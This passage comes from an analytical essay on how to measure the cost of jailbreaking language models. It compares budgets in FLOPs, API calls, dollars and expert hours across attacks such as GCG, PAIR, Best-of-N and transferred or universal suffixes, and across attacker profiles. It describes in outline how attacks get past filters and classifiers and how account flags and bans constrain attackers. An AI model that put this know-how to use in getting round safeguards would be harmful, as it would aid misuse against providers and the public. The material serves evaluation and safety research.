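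A skilled attacker model may also refuse to take part. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had models press one another, over five turns, to write essays against scientific or historical consensus. Against Claude Opus 4.7, another copy of Opus succeeded in 65% of conversations, Qwen3.5 in 58% and Grok 4.20 in 30%. In some pairings that produced no essays, the attacker model had declined the task. A count of attacker calls treats such a refusal the same as a prompt that works.

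More recent attacks make the unit even less uniform. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker is a group of agents that share notes and read one another's best attempts between tests on the target. Every target's resistance fell significantly when the attackers were more capable. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attacker model that keeps training during the attack. With the number of samples fixed at 120 per request, this raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, but the extra training doesn't appear in either column.

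An evaluator should therefore at least name the attacker model alongside the number of calls. The evaluator must also recalculate the reversal price for each attacker model, because a stronger model changes both the price of a call and the number of calls the attack needs.

### The reply from those who want one number

Separate budgets often don't settle whether a developer should release a model or which of two models a customer should choose. If one model takes more target calls to break and another takes more attacker calls, we can't say which is safer without some view of how the two kinds of call compare. Ranking attacks raises the same problem. He and colleagues order them by success rate at a given number of target calls, so attacker calls don't affect the ranking, and they average over five targets with equal weights.

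How often separate measures fail to rank two attacks depends on which measures an evaluator includes. Xu and colleagues report success, tokens and time for 13 attacks on Llama 3. If an attack must do at least as well on all three measures to dominate another, eight of the 13 can be ruled out without weighting the measures. CodeAttack dominates all eight, including PAIR and Best-of-N, but it uses ready-made templates and would look less impressive if human work were counted. If success on other models is also counted, only six attacks can be ruled out.

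An evaluator can publish both a total and its parts. Readers who object to the token prices in Timm and colleagues' dollar figures, for instance, could divide by the price per attempt and rank the models by the number of attempts instead. Automated test systems can save the necessary data with little extra effort. The system in *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reruns published attacks, stores the settings, the cost and a record of every sample.

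A safety rule can also avoid exchange rates by setting a separate limit for each resource. A model might pass, for example, if no tested attack succeeds on half of the requests within 100 target calls and 1,000 attacker calls per request. This gives a clear yes or no, but it can produce odd results near the limits. An attack that needed 101 target calls and one attacker call wouldn't count against the model, while one that needed 100 target calls and 1,000 attacker calls would. Most developers would probably worry more about the first attack, which means they already have a rough exchange rate in mind.

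## What the cost should include: ready-made prompts, training, judging and reuse

An exchange rate lets an evaluator add up an attack's costs, but the evaluator must still decide which costs to include. Someone may have written the template a year earlier, trained the attacker model for another purpose or found the suffix on a different target. Evaluators who use the same unit still disagree about whether to include such work, which helps to explain why three studies that all count FLOPs rank attacks differently.

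### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the break-even point

Suppose an attacker pays a fixed cost F once, to build an attack, and a marginal cost m for each request. Over n requests, the average cost per request is

$$\frac{F}{n} + m$$

Attack X may have a higher fixed cost than attack Y but a lower marginal cost. The two then cost the same at

$$n^{*} = \frac{F_X - F_Y}{m_Y - m_X}$$

and X is cheaper for anyone with more requests than that.

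A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost Timm and colleagues about $58 to find, at up to 9 cents per attempt. An attack that starts afresh on every request and needs 20 target calls each time would cost $1.80 per request at the same 9 cents per call, leaving out the attacker model and the judge. Over ten requests, the universal jailbreak would average $5.89 each, more than three times as much. The two attacks would break even at 58/(1.80 − 0.09), or about 34 requests. Over 100 requests, the universal jailbreak would average 67 cents each.

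If an attack succeeds on only a share p of requests, its average cost per success rises to (F/n + m)/p. A jailbreak that only just counts as universal works on 75% of requests. At that rate, its break-even point against an attack that always succeeds rises from 34 requests to about 46.

Measured in FLOPs, a reusable suffix can need thousands of requests before it takes less total computation than an attack that starts afresh each time. At the default settings of the earlier worked example, Zou and colleagues' search for one suffix over 25 requests would take up to 25 times 412,000 TFLOP, or 10.3 million. Each use of the suffix then takes 36 TFLOP, while 20 steps of PAIR take 1,000. The suffix takes less total computation than PAIR only after about 10,700 requests. Ordinary GCG repeats the whole search for every request, so the suffix takes less than GCG from the 26th request on. Most benchmarks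 contain between 100 and 300 requests, so an evaluator who divides F by the size of the benchmark would find that the suffix takes less computation per request than GCG but far more than PAIR. An attacker who sends 50,000 requests would find that the suffix takes the least of the three, provided that it kept working.

The provider may patch the $58 jailbreak. If it stops working after 20 uses, it has cost $2.99 per request, and the other attack would have been cheaper. The relevant n is therefore the number of uses before the patch. Nobody knows that number in advance, and it may depend on how openly the attacker uses the jailbreak.

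The n uses can also be spread over several models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacks merged models, which developers make by combining the parameters of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. The attacker knows the base model but not which versions were merged. The search alternates between improving the suffix and looking for the merged model that best resists it. This takes more computation than a search on one fixed model, but the suffix should also work on related models that the attacker has never seen. To test this, Zhe, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on five tasks, optimised the suffix on merges of three of the resulting versions and tried it on merges of the other two. It transferred at consistently high rates. Counting the whole search against a single target would therefore overstate the cost per target for someone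 who attacks twenty.

### The same tradeoff inside a single attack

A fixed cost can be as small as the computation needed to read one prompt. *Escaping Alignment* analyses a form of Best-of-N in which the attacker draws N variants of a request and samples M responses to each. The target has to read every new variant, but it can keep the result in memory and write further responses without reading the variant again. If reading takes as much computation as r responses, the total is

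$$C(N, M) = N(r + M)$$

According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the best number of responses per variant, M, depends on which resource the attacker wants to limit. If it is target calls, M should be 1, because some variants work better than others and two responses to the same variant therefore tend to fail together. Suppose half of the variants work half the time and the rest never work. Two responses to one variant both fail 62.5% of the time, while single responses to two different variants both fail 56.3% of the time.

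To minimize FLOPs, it is better to sample a few responses per variant, because they share the computation needed to read it. With the success chances that the paper fitted to its data, the best M is 2.6 when r is 0.4 (a 100-token prompt and a 250-token reply) and 9.1 when r is 4 (a 1,000-token prompt and the same reply length). Tuning a Best-of-N attack to save target calls therefore wastes some computation, and vice versa. An evaluator who runs only one version and reports both FLOPs and target calls will make the attack look less efficient than it could be on one of the two measures.

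Work done once in advance can also reduce the number of samples that each request needs. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* compares a small Llama 3.2 model with and without a suffix from GCG. After many samples, the remaining failures are mostly on requests that the model almost always answers safely. The suffix changes how common such requests are, which changes how fast the success rate grows with the number of samples. A team that reports only the samples drawn after adding the suffix would attribute to sampling a gain that came from the earlier search for the suffix.

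### Work done before the first request

Boreiko and colleagues count only the computation that an algorithm uses to produce a jailbreak, which excludes anything prepared before the run. They concede that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would therefore count as a zero-FLOP attack. They also acknowledge that their measure leaves out some of the work behind random search, which starts from a template and a suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues had already prepared. They defend the omission by arguing that developers will probably patch newer models against such texts, so an attack that depends on them won't last.

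This is a good reason to worry less about such attacks, but not to count their cost as zero, because a patch reduces n and so raises F/n.

Zero may still be the right figure for some purposes. Someone who finds a working jailbreak on a forum pays nothing for the months other people spent on it, and a developer who wants to predict misuse should use that person's cost. A developer who wants to know whether new safeguards are harder to break than old ones needs the cost of the original search, whoever paid for it. If the new safeguards stop every public template and only a month of expert work gets past them, the cost has risen from zero to a month's wages. The earlier zero would be correct, but it would not measure how hard the old safeguards were to break before a working template was available.

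Evaluators are also inconsistent about what they treat as free. Nobody counts the pretraining of PAIR's attacker model, although it took far more computation than any jailbreak search. The usual reason is that the attacker can download the model, but the attacker can download a ready-made template too. The model is useful against any target, while a template may work on only a few and may stop working when someone patches it. This difference affects how soon the attacker needs a replacement, but not the cost of the first copy.

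The cost of a jailbreak often lies between zero and the full cost of searching for one. When someone rewrites a published jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues did with most of their building blocks, the cost includes the work of adapting it but not the work of discovering it.

Preparation can make up a much larger share of the total effort for an easy target than for a hard one. JailbreakBench's counts for random search (about two queries per request on Vicuna and 1,000 on GPT-4) leave out the search for the starting suffix. If that search took one full run of 10,000 trials, spreading it over the benchmark's 100 requests would add 100 trials to each, raising the figure for Vicuna from about 2 to 102 and the figure for GPT-4 from about 1,000 to 1,100. The trials may also have run on another model, in which case the target's provider saw none of them. The time people spent writing the template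 is harder to add because no one recorded it.

The cost of training an attacker model is easier to estimate. With a 7-billion-parameter model and examples of 500 tokens, one pass through the 1,500 examples that Panfilov and colleagues used for fine-tuning would take about 31,500 TFLOP, roughly the same as 31 PAIR searches of 20 steps. Spread over 100 requests, this adds 315 TFLOP to each search, increasing its computation by nearly a third. But they used their attacker models on many targets, and spread over tens of thousands of searches, the training would add very little to each.

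Some attacks learn while they run, so even their marginal cost depends on n. AutoDAN-Turbo has a warm-up phase, and He and colleagues mention newer systems that carry skills over from one request to the next. In these systems, the hundredth request takes fewer resources than the first because the system has learned from the previous 99. The average cost then falls as the benchmark gets longer, even if the attack and target stay the same. For example, a warm-up of 400 calls adds four calls per request on a benchmark of 100 requests, but two on one of 200. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing F and m separately, with m measured after the warm-up, so that readers can use their own n.

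### Prompts optimised on a different model

An attacker can reduce the computation needed for a gradient search by running it on a small open model, called a surrogate, and sending the result to the real target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with GCG. In their results, the surrogate is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and the target is Qwen3-8B. By the formula for GCG, ten steps take about 130 TFLOP on this surrogate, compared with 2,100 on a model the size of the target. However, their description of the method lists a surrogate with 8 billion parameters, in which case the search would take the larger amount.

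Within ten steps, the transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and on 6% of those in JailbreakBench. The success rate rose over the first few steps, then levelled off despite further computation on the surrogate. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the suffix and the robustness of the target limit the success rate. By contrast, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that more computation predictably improves success when an attacker optimises directly on the target.

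However, the plateau covers only ten steps, a small fraction of a default GCG run. By the two-hundredth step, success might rise again, or the suffix might overfit the surrogate and transfer less well. The experiment also used only one surrogate, so it supports only the claim that a little more computation on one very small model doesn't help. A larger surrogate, or several at once, might produce a higher success rate.

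Transfer also depends on the target's safety training. Boreiko and colleagues optimised prompts on Llama 2 7B and sent them to three GPT models and three large open models. The prompts were least effective against Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. They were much more effective against Hermes 3, which other developers had made from the same base model without safety training.

A ceiling changes the arithmetic of reuse. If p is stuck at 15%, no amount of spending gives the attacker an answer to the other 85% of requests, so "cost per success" describes only the requests that were easy to begin with. The attacker may still want to try the transferred suffix first and fall back on another attack when it fails. This saves money if

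$$\frac{F}{n} + m < p\,c$$

where c is the cost of the other attack per request. With a default GCG run on the target as the fallback, the right-hand side is 15% of 412,000 TFLOP, or about 62,000. The transferred suffix costs a tiny fraction of that and is well worth trying. With 20 steps of PAIR as the fallback, the right-hand side is only 150 TFLOP. Ten steps on the surrogate and one judged response from the target take about 167, so the attacker would do slightly better to start with PAIR. The real saving is probably smaller still, because the requests on which a transferred suffix works are likely to be those on which PAIR succeeds early.

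### Whose expense is the judge?

Ehghaghi and colleagues add a judge call to every step of every attack, while Boreiko and colleagues count the judge only when it is part of the attack's own algorithm. This choice can affect the total more than anything the attack does, since the judge accounted for 32 of the 36 TFLOP in a template step in the earlier worked example.

PAIR needs the judge's scores to run, so the computation for judging has to count as part of the attack. A template attack never uses the judge's verdicts to write prompts. If verdicts that only measure the result are excluded from the attack's total, a template step falls to 4 TFLOP while a PAIR step stays at 50 TFLOP. PAIR then uses 12.5 times as much computation per step as a template attack, instead of 1.4 times.

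But a judge's verdict can also tell the attacker when to stop. Both C@0.5 and the average number of target calls assume that the attack ends at its first success, which requires the attacker to recognise that success. Otherwise, the attacker has to run every step and sort the responses afterwards. For a template attack with the model sizes in the worked example, ten unjudged responses take 40 TFLOP, hardly more than a single response with a verdict, but the attacker then has to read up to ten responses. For GCG with a response after every step, stopping early saves hundreds of TFLOP for each step avoided, far more than a judge call uses.

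An evaluator should therefore include the judge in an attack's cost whenever the attack, as reported, needed the judge's verdicts to choose its next step or decide when to stop. Any other verdicts count as part of the evaluation. For example, the final scoring of an attack that runs to its limit is excluded, but if an attack's reported cost is lower because it stopped early, that cost should include the verdicts used to decide when to stop.

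By this standard, Boreiko and colleagues seem to have undercounted the computation random search needs. Their version stops when the probability of the desired first word exceeds 0.99, which the attacker can observe without a judge. Afterwards, they sorted the intermediate prompts by computation, had the judge check the responses at ten points, and apparently recorded the computation at the point where the judge found a jailbreak. An attacker without that judge would have kept searching until the probability exceeded 0.99.

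A defence can also increase the computation an attack needs. Boreiko and colleagues tested two filters that block unnatural-looking prompts sent to Llama 2 7B. One scores a prompt by how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is, and the other by the probability the model itself assigns to the text. Random search has to check its candidate prompts against the filter, and the second filter takes far more computation to run. The attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests with either filter, but the median computation was 5.2 × 10^16 FLOPs with the first and 2.3 × 10^17 with the second. The cost of the attack should include this extra computation, even though it didn't lower the success rate.

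A cheap judge doesn't always reduce the cost of an attack. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that checking only how a response begins greatly overstates GCG's success compared with GPT-4o's judgments. An attacker who relies on such a check will often stop too soon, with a useless answer.

### Successes and useful answers

A response can satisfy the judge and still be of little use. One approach, used by He and colleagues, is to have GPT-4o score each response from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and wrong instructions are useless to an attacker.

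Accuracy is easier to test with questions that have known answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, with and without a jailbreak around the question. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a cipher. The loss in accuracy is known as the jailbreak tax. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its usual performance, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

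If a jailbroken model keeps a share u of its usual performance, the cost per useful answer is roughly

$$\frac{F/n + m}{p\,u}$$

The tax raises this cost by about 49% for Haiku 4.5 and about 8% for Opus 4.6. Only the larger correction could reverse the order of two attacks as close as a template step at 36 TFLOP and a PAIR step at 50 TFLOP, and neither would matter in a comparison with a default GCG search. The two figures suggest that the correction will shrink as models improve.

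The 28 jailbreaks differ widely, which averages over them don't show. Some complex ciphers, such as one based on Fibonacci numbers, got between 52% and 92% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers but reduced the model's performance by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% past them and reduced performance by less than 5%. At the lower ends of these ranges, an attacker would need about 2.9 attempts per useful answer with such a cipher and 1.1 with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Boundary Point Jailbreaking has the higher fixed cost because it requires a long automated search, but Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 usable prefixes from a single run. If such a run costs $330, as in the experiment by Davies and colleagues, spreading that cost over 1,000 requests adds 33 cents to each.

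The performance loss also rises with the difficulty of the task. Averaged over all the models, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 12.0% on the benchmark that depends least on reasoning and by 21.8% on the one that depends on it most. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, one that requires a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. At that rate, each useful result would cost 67% more. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more, so an attack that takes more computation to process may also return worse answers.

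These figures may understate what an attacker would lose. For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best result, which they could identify because they knew the correct answers. An attacker who doesn't know them can't choose as well or tell which responses are wrong. If one wrong step ruins a procedure, checking every step may take more work than the jailbreak did.

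The study covers GCG suffixes, which barely reduced performance on any of the models. It doesn't cover PAIR or TAP, because all 28 jailbreaks wrap the question in fixed text. In PAIR and TAP, an attacker model rewrites the request and may change its meaning, so the target may accurately answer a different question. Measuring the useful answers from such attacks would require a judge that compares each response with the original request.

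### Why studies that all count FLOPs disagree

Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks that search token by token succeed most often. Without a filter for unnatural text, random search succeeded on an average of 89% of 300 HarmBench requests across ten open models, GCG on 28% and PAIR on 13%. With the filter, and with the attacks adapted to get past it, the averages were 82%, 24% and 13%.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared optimisation, self-refinement by prompting, sampling with selection, and genetic search on several families of models, and found that prompting tended to use computation most efficiently. To find out why, they started prompting and optimisation attacks from the same point, and found that a rewrite by a model improved the prompt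 more effectively than an optimisation step did. Ehghaghi and colleagues found instead that fixed templates took the least computation on every model they attacked directly.

The designs of the first and third studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Boreiko and colleagues | Ehghaghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | ten models, 1 to 13 billion parameters, mostly Llama and Gemma | nine models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3 and Qwen |
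| GCG's limit | 500 steps of 512 candidates | 10 steps of 128 candidates |
| PAIR's limit | 20 conversations of 3 steps | 1 conversation of 10 steps |
| PAIR's attacker model | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Ready-made text | template and suffix for random search | eight templates |
| Stopping rule | each attack's own | first response the judge accepts |
| Final judge compares response with | original request | prompt the attack sent |
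| Judge's computation | counted if the attack uses it | always counted |
| Average success, GCG | 28% | 66% |
| Average success, PAIR | 13% | 85% |

Part of the conflict may come from asking different questions. Boreiko and colleagues' averages give the success rate at the end of a long run, while Wang and colleagues ask how fast success rises with computation. They fit a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form this is

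$$S(C) = a\left(1 - e^{-C/b}\right)$$

where a is the ceiling and b determines how much computation it takes to approach it. Suppose that a prompting attack has a ceiling of 30% and a b of 500 TFLOP, and that a search attack has a ceiling of 90% and a b of 20,000. After 500 TFLOP, the prompting attack has succeeded on 19% of requests and the search attack on 2%. The curves cross at about 8,100 TFLOP, and by 40,000 the search attack leads by 78% to 30%. Both studies could report such a pair of attacks correctly and name different winners. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Wang and colleagues also place prompting attacks among those with high success.

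Ready-made text probably explains more. Random search won in one study and fixed templates in another, and both start from text that people had already written. The work of writing that text isn't counted. GCG starts from only the bare request and a row of exclamation marks. Boreiko and colleagues allowed random search at most 100,000 trials, whereas GCG may test 256,000 candidates, so a larger limit doesn't explain why random search won. A good template can also work well alone. For example, using a single CodeAttack template and one target call, He and colleagues reached 62% success on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues didn't run GCG inside the template or random search without it, so we can't tell how much of their 89% success rate is due to the search.

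The ten-step limit matters mainly for GCG, which changes one token per step, so after ten steps at least half of its 20-token suffix is still exclamation marks. Attacks that use an attacker model lose less from this limit. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), more than half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and few came after the third. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that its attack needed a median of fewer than ten rounds on 31 of 40 models, but the hardest request on one model took 926 rounds.

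Even so, more steps wouldn't have given GCG the lowest C@0.5 in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study. A longer run could make an infinite C@0.5 finite, but it couldn't lower the values GCG had already reached within ten steps, which were all higher than PAIR's. Different settings within each step might have lowered those values.

Step limits also can't explain the last two rows of the table. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave GCG 1/200 of the search and PAIR a sixth of the attempts that Boreiko and colleagues did, yet both attacks succeeded far more often. Their targets must have been easier, their judge more lenient, or both. Boreiko and colleagues gave every target Llama 2's system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, and cite evidence that such prompts greatly reduce the success of basic attacks. The prompt could have hurt PAIR more than a token-level search, but they didn't run the attacks without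 it.

The choice of judge may explain why PAIR beats GCG in one study and loses to it in the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues' judge is given the attack's prompt and the target's response, but not the original request. This makes little difference for GCG, because its prompt still contains the request, but PAIR's attacker model can gradually replace the request with something harmless. In one of the published examples, a request for help with illegal downloads had become, by the tenth step, a request for a guide to sharing open-source software. The target supplied the guide and the judge recorded a jailbreak. Boreiko and colleagues' judge compares the response with the original request, so it would probably have rejected this one. But their version of PAIR is also at a disadvantage, because it stops once Mixtral, the attack's internal judge, accepts a response, and the attack fails if the final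 judge then rejects it.

The estimate of PAIR's computation also depends on how the attacker model's size is counted. Boreiko and colleagues multiply tokens by model size, and Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on each token. A count based on the full size would put the computation for its calls at 3.6 times the actual amount. This wouldn't change PAIR's 13% success rate, but it would shift its curve to the right on a graph of success against FLOPs.

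The judge would be the easiest of these differences to test. Ehghaghi and colleagues' system records every prompt and response, so a judge could read the saved responses again alongside the original requests, without any new attacks. Testing the effect of the template would require new runs, with GCG, random search and PAIR each starting once from the template and once from the bare request, using the same target and safety prompt.

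## Which measure fits which attacker

Two evaluators can agree on which costs to include and still choose different units, because they are thinking of attackers who are likely to run short of different things. Boreiko and colleagues give the attacker the target's weights and a budget in FLOPs, while He and colleagues count target calls because their attacker is a customer whose account the provider may suspend. Timm and colleagues set their prices for an attacker who tries to spend as few dollars as possible.

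### What a scarce resource is worth

Suppose an attacker wants the best possible chance of success and has a limit on each resource. Let x_j be the amount of resource j that the attacker uses, b_j the most they can use, and S(x) the chance of success or, over many requests, the expected number of successes. The best result within the limits is

$$V(b)=\max_{x}\,S(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_j\le b_j\ \text{for every } j$$

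A little more of resource j is worth however much it raises V. Economists call this the shadow price:

$$\lambda_j=\frac{\partial V}{\partial b_j},\qquad \lambda_j\,(b_j-x_j)=0$$

A resource that the best plan doesn't use up has a price of zero by the second equation, since a slightly higher limit would only add to the leftovers. The exchange rate between attacker calls and target calls is λ_A/λ_T, the number of target calls the attacker would give up for one more attacker call.

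In He and colleagues' counts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, ReNeLLM needed one target call and 17.5 attacker calls per request at 60% success, while PAIR probably averaged about seven of each. An attacker who has thousands of requests and is limited to 4,000 target calls and 100,000 attacker calls would use ReNeLLM throughout, which covers 4,000 requests and leaves 30,000 attacker calls unused. The exchange rate is zero because one more target call would cover one more request, while one more attacker call would add nothing.

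If the attacker has only 12,250 attacker calls, both target calls and attacker calls run out. The best plan is then to use each attack on 500 requests, for a total of 1,000, whereas ReNeLLM alone would cover 700 and PAIR alone 571. An extra target call would cover another 1/11 of a request and an extra attacker call about 1/19, so an attacker call is worth roughly 0.57 target calls, which is the reversal price between the two attacks on these rounded figures. The two examples differ only in the attacker's limit.

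A marginal value of zero applies only to small changes in the compute budget. An attacker with 300,000 TFLOP can't finish a default GCG run, which takes 412,000. A few more TFLOP wouldn't help, but another 112,000 might help a lot.

Money gives attackers a shared exchange rate between the resources they can buy. An attacker who can buy both GPU time and API tokens buys whichever adds more success per dollar, until another dollar adds the same amount of success spent on either. At that point, the rate at which the attacker would trade GPU time for tokens equals the ratio of their market prices, so it is the same for everyone who buys both at those prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues' proposal to convert FLOPs into dollars requires a rate of this kind.

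Some resources can't be bought, or can be bought only in part. According to *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, Anthropic assigns customers to usage tiers automatically, and they can't move up by making a deposit or purchase, though they can ask for higher limits. Money can therefore serve as a common measure only for resources that are sold on a market. For other resources, how much one is worth in terms of another depends on the attacker.

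### Someone who holds the weights

An attacker who has downloaded the model can call it without limits or per-call fees, so they are more likely to run out of computation. A default GCG run for a single request would cost only about $3.60 in GPU rent, but computation becomes scarce for attackers who have many requests or very little hardware.

FLOPs are the best main measure here because an evaluator doesn't know which machine the attacker owns. The evaluator should also report memory and running time on a stated GPU. An attacker whose GPU has less than the 72 GB of memory that GCG used in Chao and colleagues' test can't run the attack in that form, however long they wait.

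Boreiko and colleagues chose FLOPs as the budget in their threat model without data on what real attackers run short of, so the match between this measure and the attacker rests on argument. Timm and colleagues also point out that people who hold the weights can interfere with the model directly, so the cost of a jailbreak is at most an upper limit on what a harmful answer costs them.

### Quotas and suspensions

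An API customer can hit a quota or lose their account. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. The lowest published rate limits for the Claude Fable 5 models allow 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute, though new customers may start with less. At 250 tokens a reply, the token limit allows 400 replies a minute, so a test that made 10,000 calls (100 for each of 100 requests) would take 25 minutes.

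The rate limits would hardly slow such an attack, but the spending cap might stop it. At 9 cents per call, the highest figure in the Grok search, $500 buys about 5,600 calls, little more than half of Best-of-N's usual limit for a single request. The whole Boundary Point Jailbreaking run cost $330, which is below the lowest cap. Even when the cap would stop an attack, the provider may act before the attacker reaches it, because at the filter rates that He and colleagues measured on Claude, roughly 800 to 2,200 of those 5,600 calls would be filtered.

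All three of the large providers describe penalties for repeated violations:

- According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. Customers who repeatedly send high-risk requests get errors and a warning, and they lose access to the model if they continue past a set period, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user after a violation it is confident about, and it currently has no way to lift such a block.
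- Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers who pass certain thresholds of suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to its cyber models. The whole organisation may lose access if it hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each user.
- Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for API customers to thresholds of violating behaviour across the entire account. Repeated violations can lead to a ban.
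- Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy, the company keeps prompts and responses for 55 days to look for violations. It may contact the customer, limit or suspend access, or close the account after serious violations.

Even a failed jailbreak may count against an account, because OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses the company may prohibit.

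These policies support counting flagged calls separately from other calls. They don't show how large the penalty for a flag should be, because the companies don't state in them how many flags lead to a suspension. The policies describe warnings before bans, which fits a rising penalty, like the one in Menon and Cheng's proposed score, better than a flat penalty per call.

Existing measures also fit the policies badly because Anthropic's thresholds apply to the whole account, while ASR@B gives each request a fresh budget. An evaluator could instead count an attack's successes before its account reaches a fixed number of flags. If an account stays open through 50 filtered calls, then at the rates He and colleagues recorded on Claude, variant A of their attack would get about 16 successes from the account and the complete attack about four.

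Attackers risk losing their accounts. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and reported 1.45 million bans for the second half. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times the number a year earlier.

But the totals don't show how likely a jailbreaker is to get caught. They include bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many violators it missed. Some of the bans were also mistakes, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11% of those that users appealed.

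### A novice with little money

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low, concerns a hypothetical developer.

By that definition, lack of money doesn't stop a novice. FAR.AI's average price for a Grok jailbreak, $58, is 0.2% of $30,000, and even the $14,200 lower bound for the models it couldn't break is less than half. Money does limit a much poorer attacker. Someone with $200 could pay for the average Grok jailbreak but not the average Gemini jailbreak, which costs $278.

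Clymer and colleagues use time as the main measure. Members of a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. The developer then works out how much longer a misuse attempt would take:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

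Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of causing the harm after a given time, p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. If 40% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, the safeguards deter three quarters of those who would otherwise have persisted long enough.

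Clymer and colleagues concede that the inputs to this calculation are highly uncertain. Their red-teamers are also meant to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, so the measured hours should be lower than a real novice would need. This errs on the side of caution in a safety case, but it makes the hours a poor estimate of a novice's effort.

### A funded team of experts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes attackers with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, from well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. If a model could help such a team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably.

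With $1 million, the team could pay FAR.AI's $14,200 about 70 times, so API charges are unlikely to be its main limit. Its PhDs may be skilled in biology but not in jailbreaking. Expert hours are therefore the natural main measure. Calendar time also matters because a provider may patch a jailbreak while the team is still working. Anthropic's policy supports the assumptions about money and staff, but the claim that jailbreaking skill is the main limit rests on argument alone.

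Some targets can be jailbroken without this team running out of any resource. Even the seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed for some models would cost only $700 at $100 an hour. Every resource then has a shadow price of zero, and the choice of unit doesn't affect whether the team succeeds. At the same wage, $1 million buys 10,000 hours, so the measure starts to matter when a jailbreak takes thousands of expert hours or when more hours stop helping.

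### A developer that tests its own model

A developer testing its own model pays for computation rather than API tokens, and it doesn't suspend its testers' accounts. Before a release, it may run out of GPU time or of people to check the results. GPU-hours suit this case better than FLOPs because the developer knows which machines it has.

FAR.AI's experiment gives a rough idea of the scale, although FAR.AI is an outside tester. Without the screening stages, testing all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. Human review could be as large a burden. If nearly all the attempts failed and the judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, people would have to read about 12,000 false alarms.

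GPU-hours help a developer choose between tests, but they don't measure how hard its model is for outsiders to break. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to estimate that difficulty from the developer's own test. Red-teamers keep their accounts throughout the main test, and the developer adds time to their score whenever a real user would have been banned. This lets the developer run the test without interruptions and still report the result in terms of an attacker's time.

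### The assignments

| Attacker | Likely to run out first | Main measure | Report beside it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of open weights | Computation | FLOPs | Memory and running time on a stated GPU | Argument alone |
| API customer | The provider's tolerance of violations | Flagged target calls per success | ASR@B, counting all target calls | Providers' policies, without numerical thresholds |
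| Novice with little money | Time and skill | Novice hours | Dollars | A published threat model for a hypothetical developer |
| Funded team with experts | Jailbreaking skill | Expert hours | Calendar time | Policy for money and staff, argument alone for the scarcity of skill |
| Developer testing its own model | GPU time before release | GPU-hours | Hours of human review | Argument alone |

The table gives a starting point for each attacker. It is less useful when an attacker fits two rows or can trade one limited resource for another.

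### Hard cases

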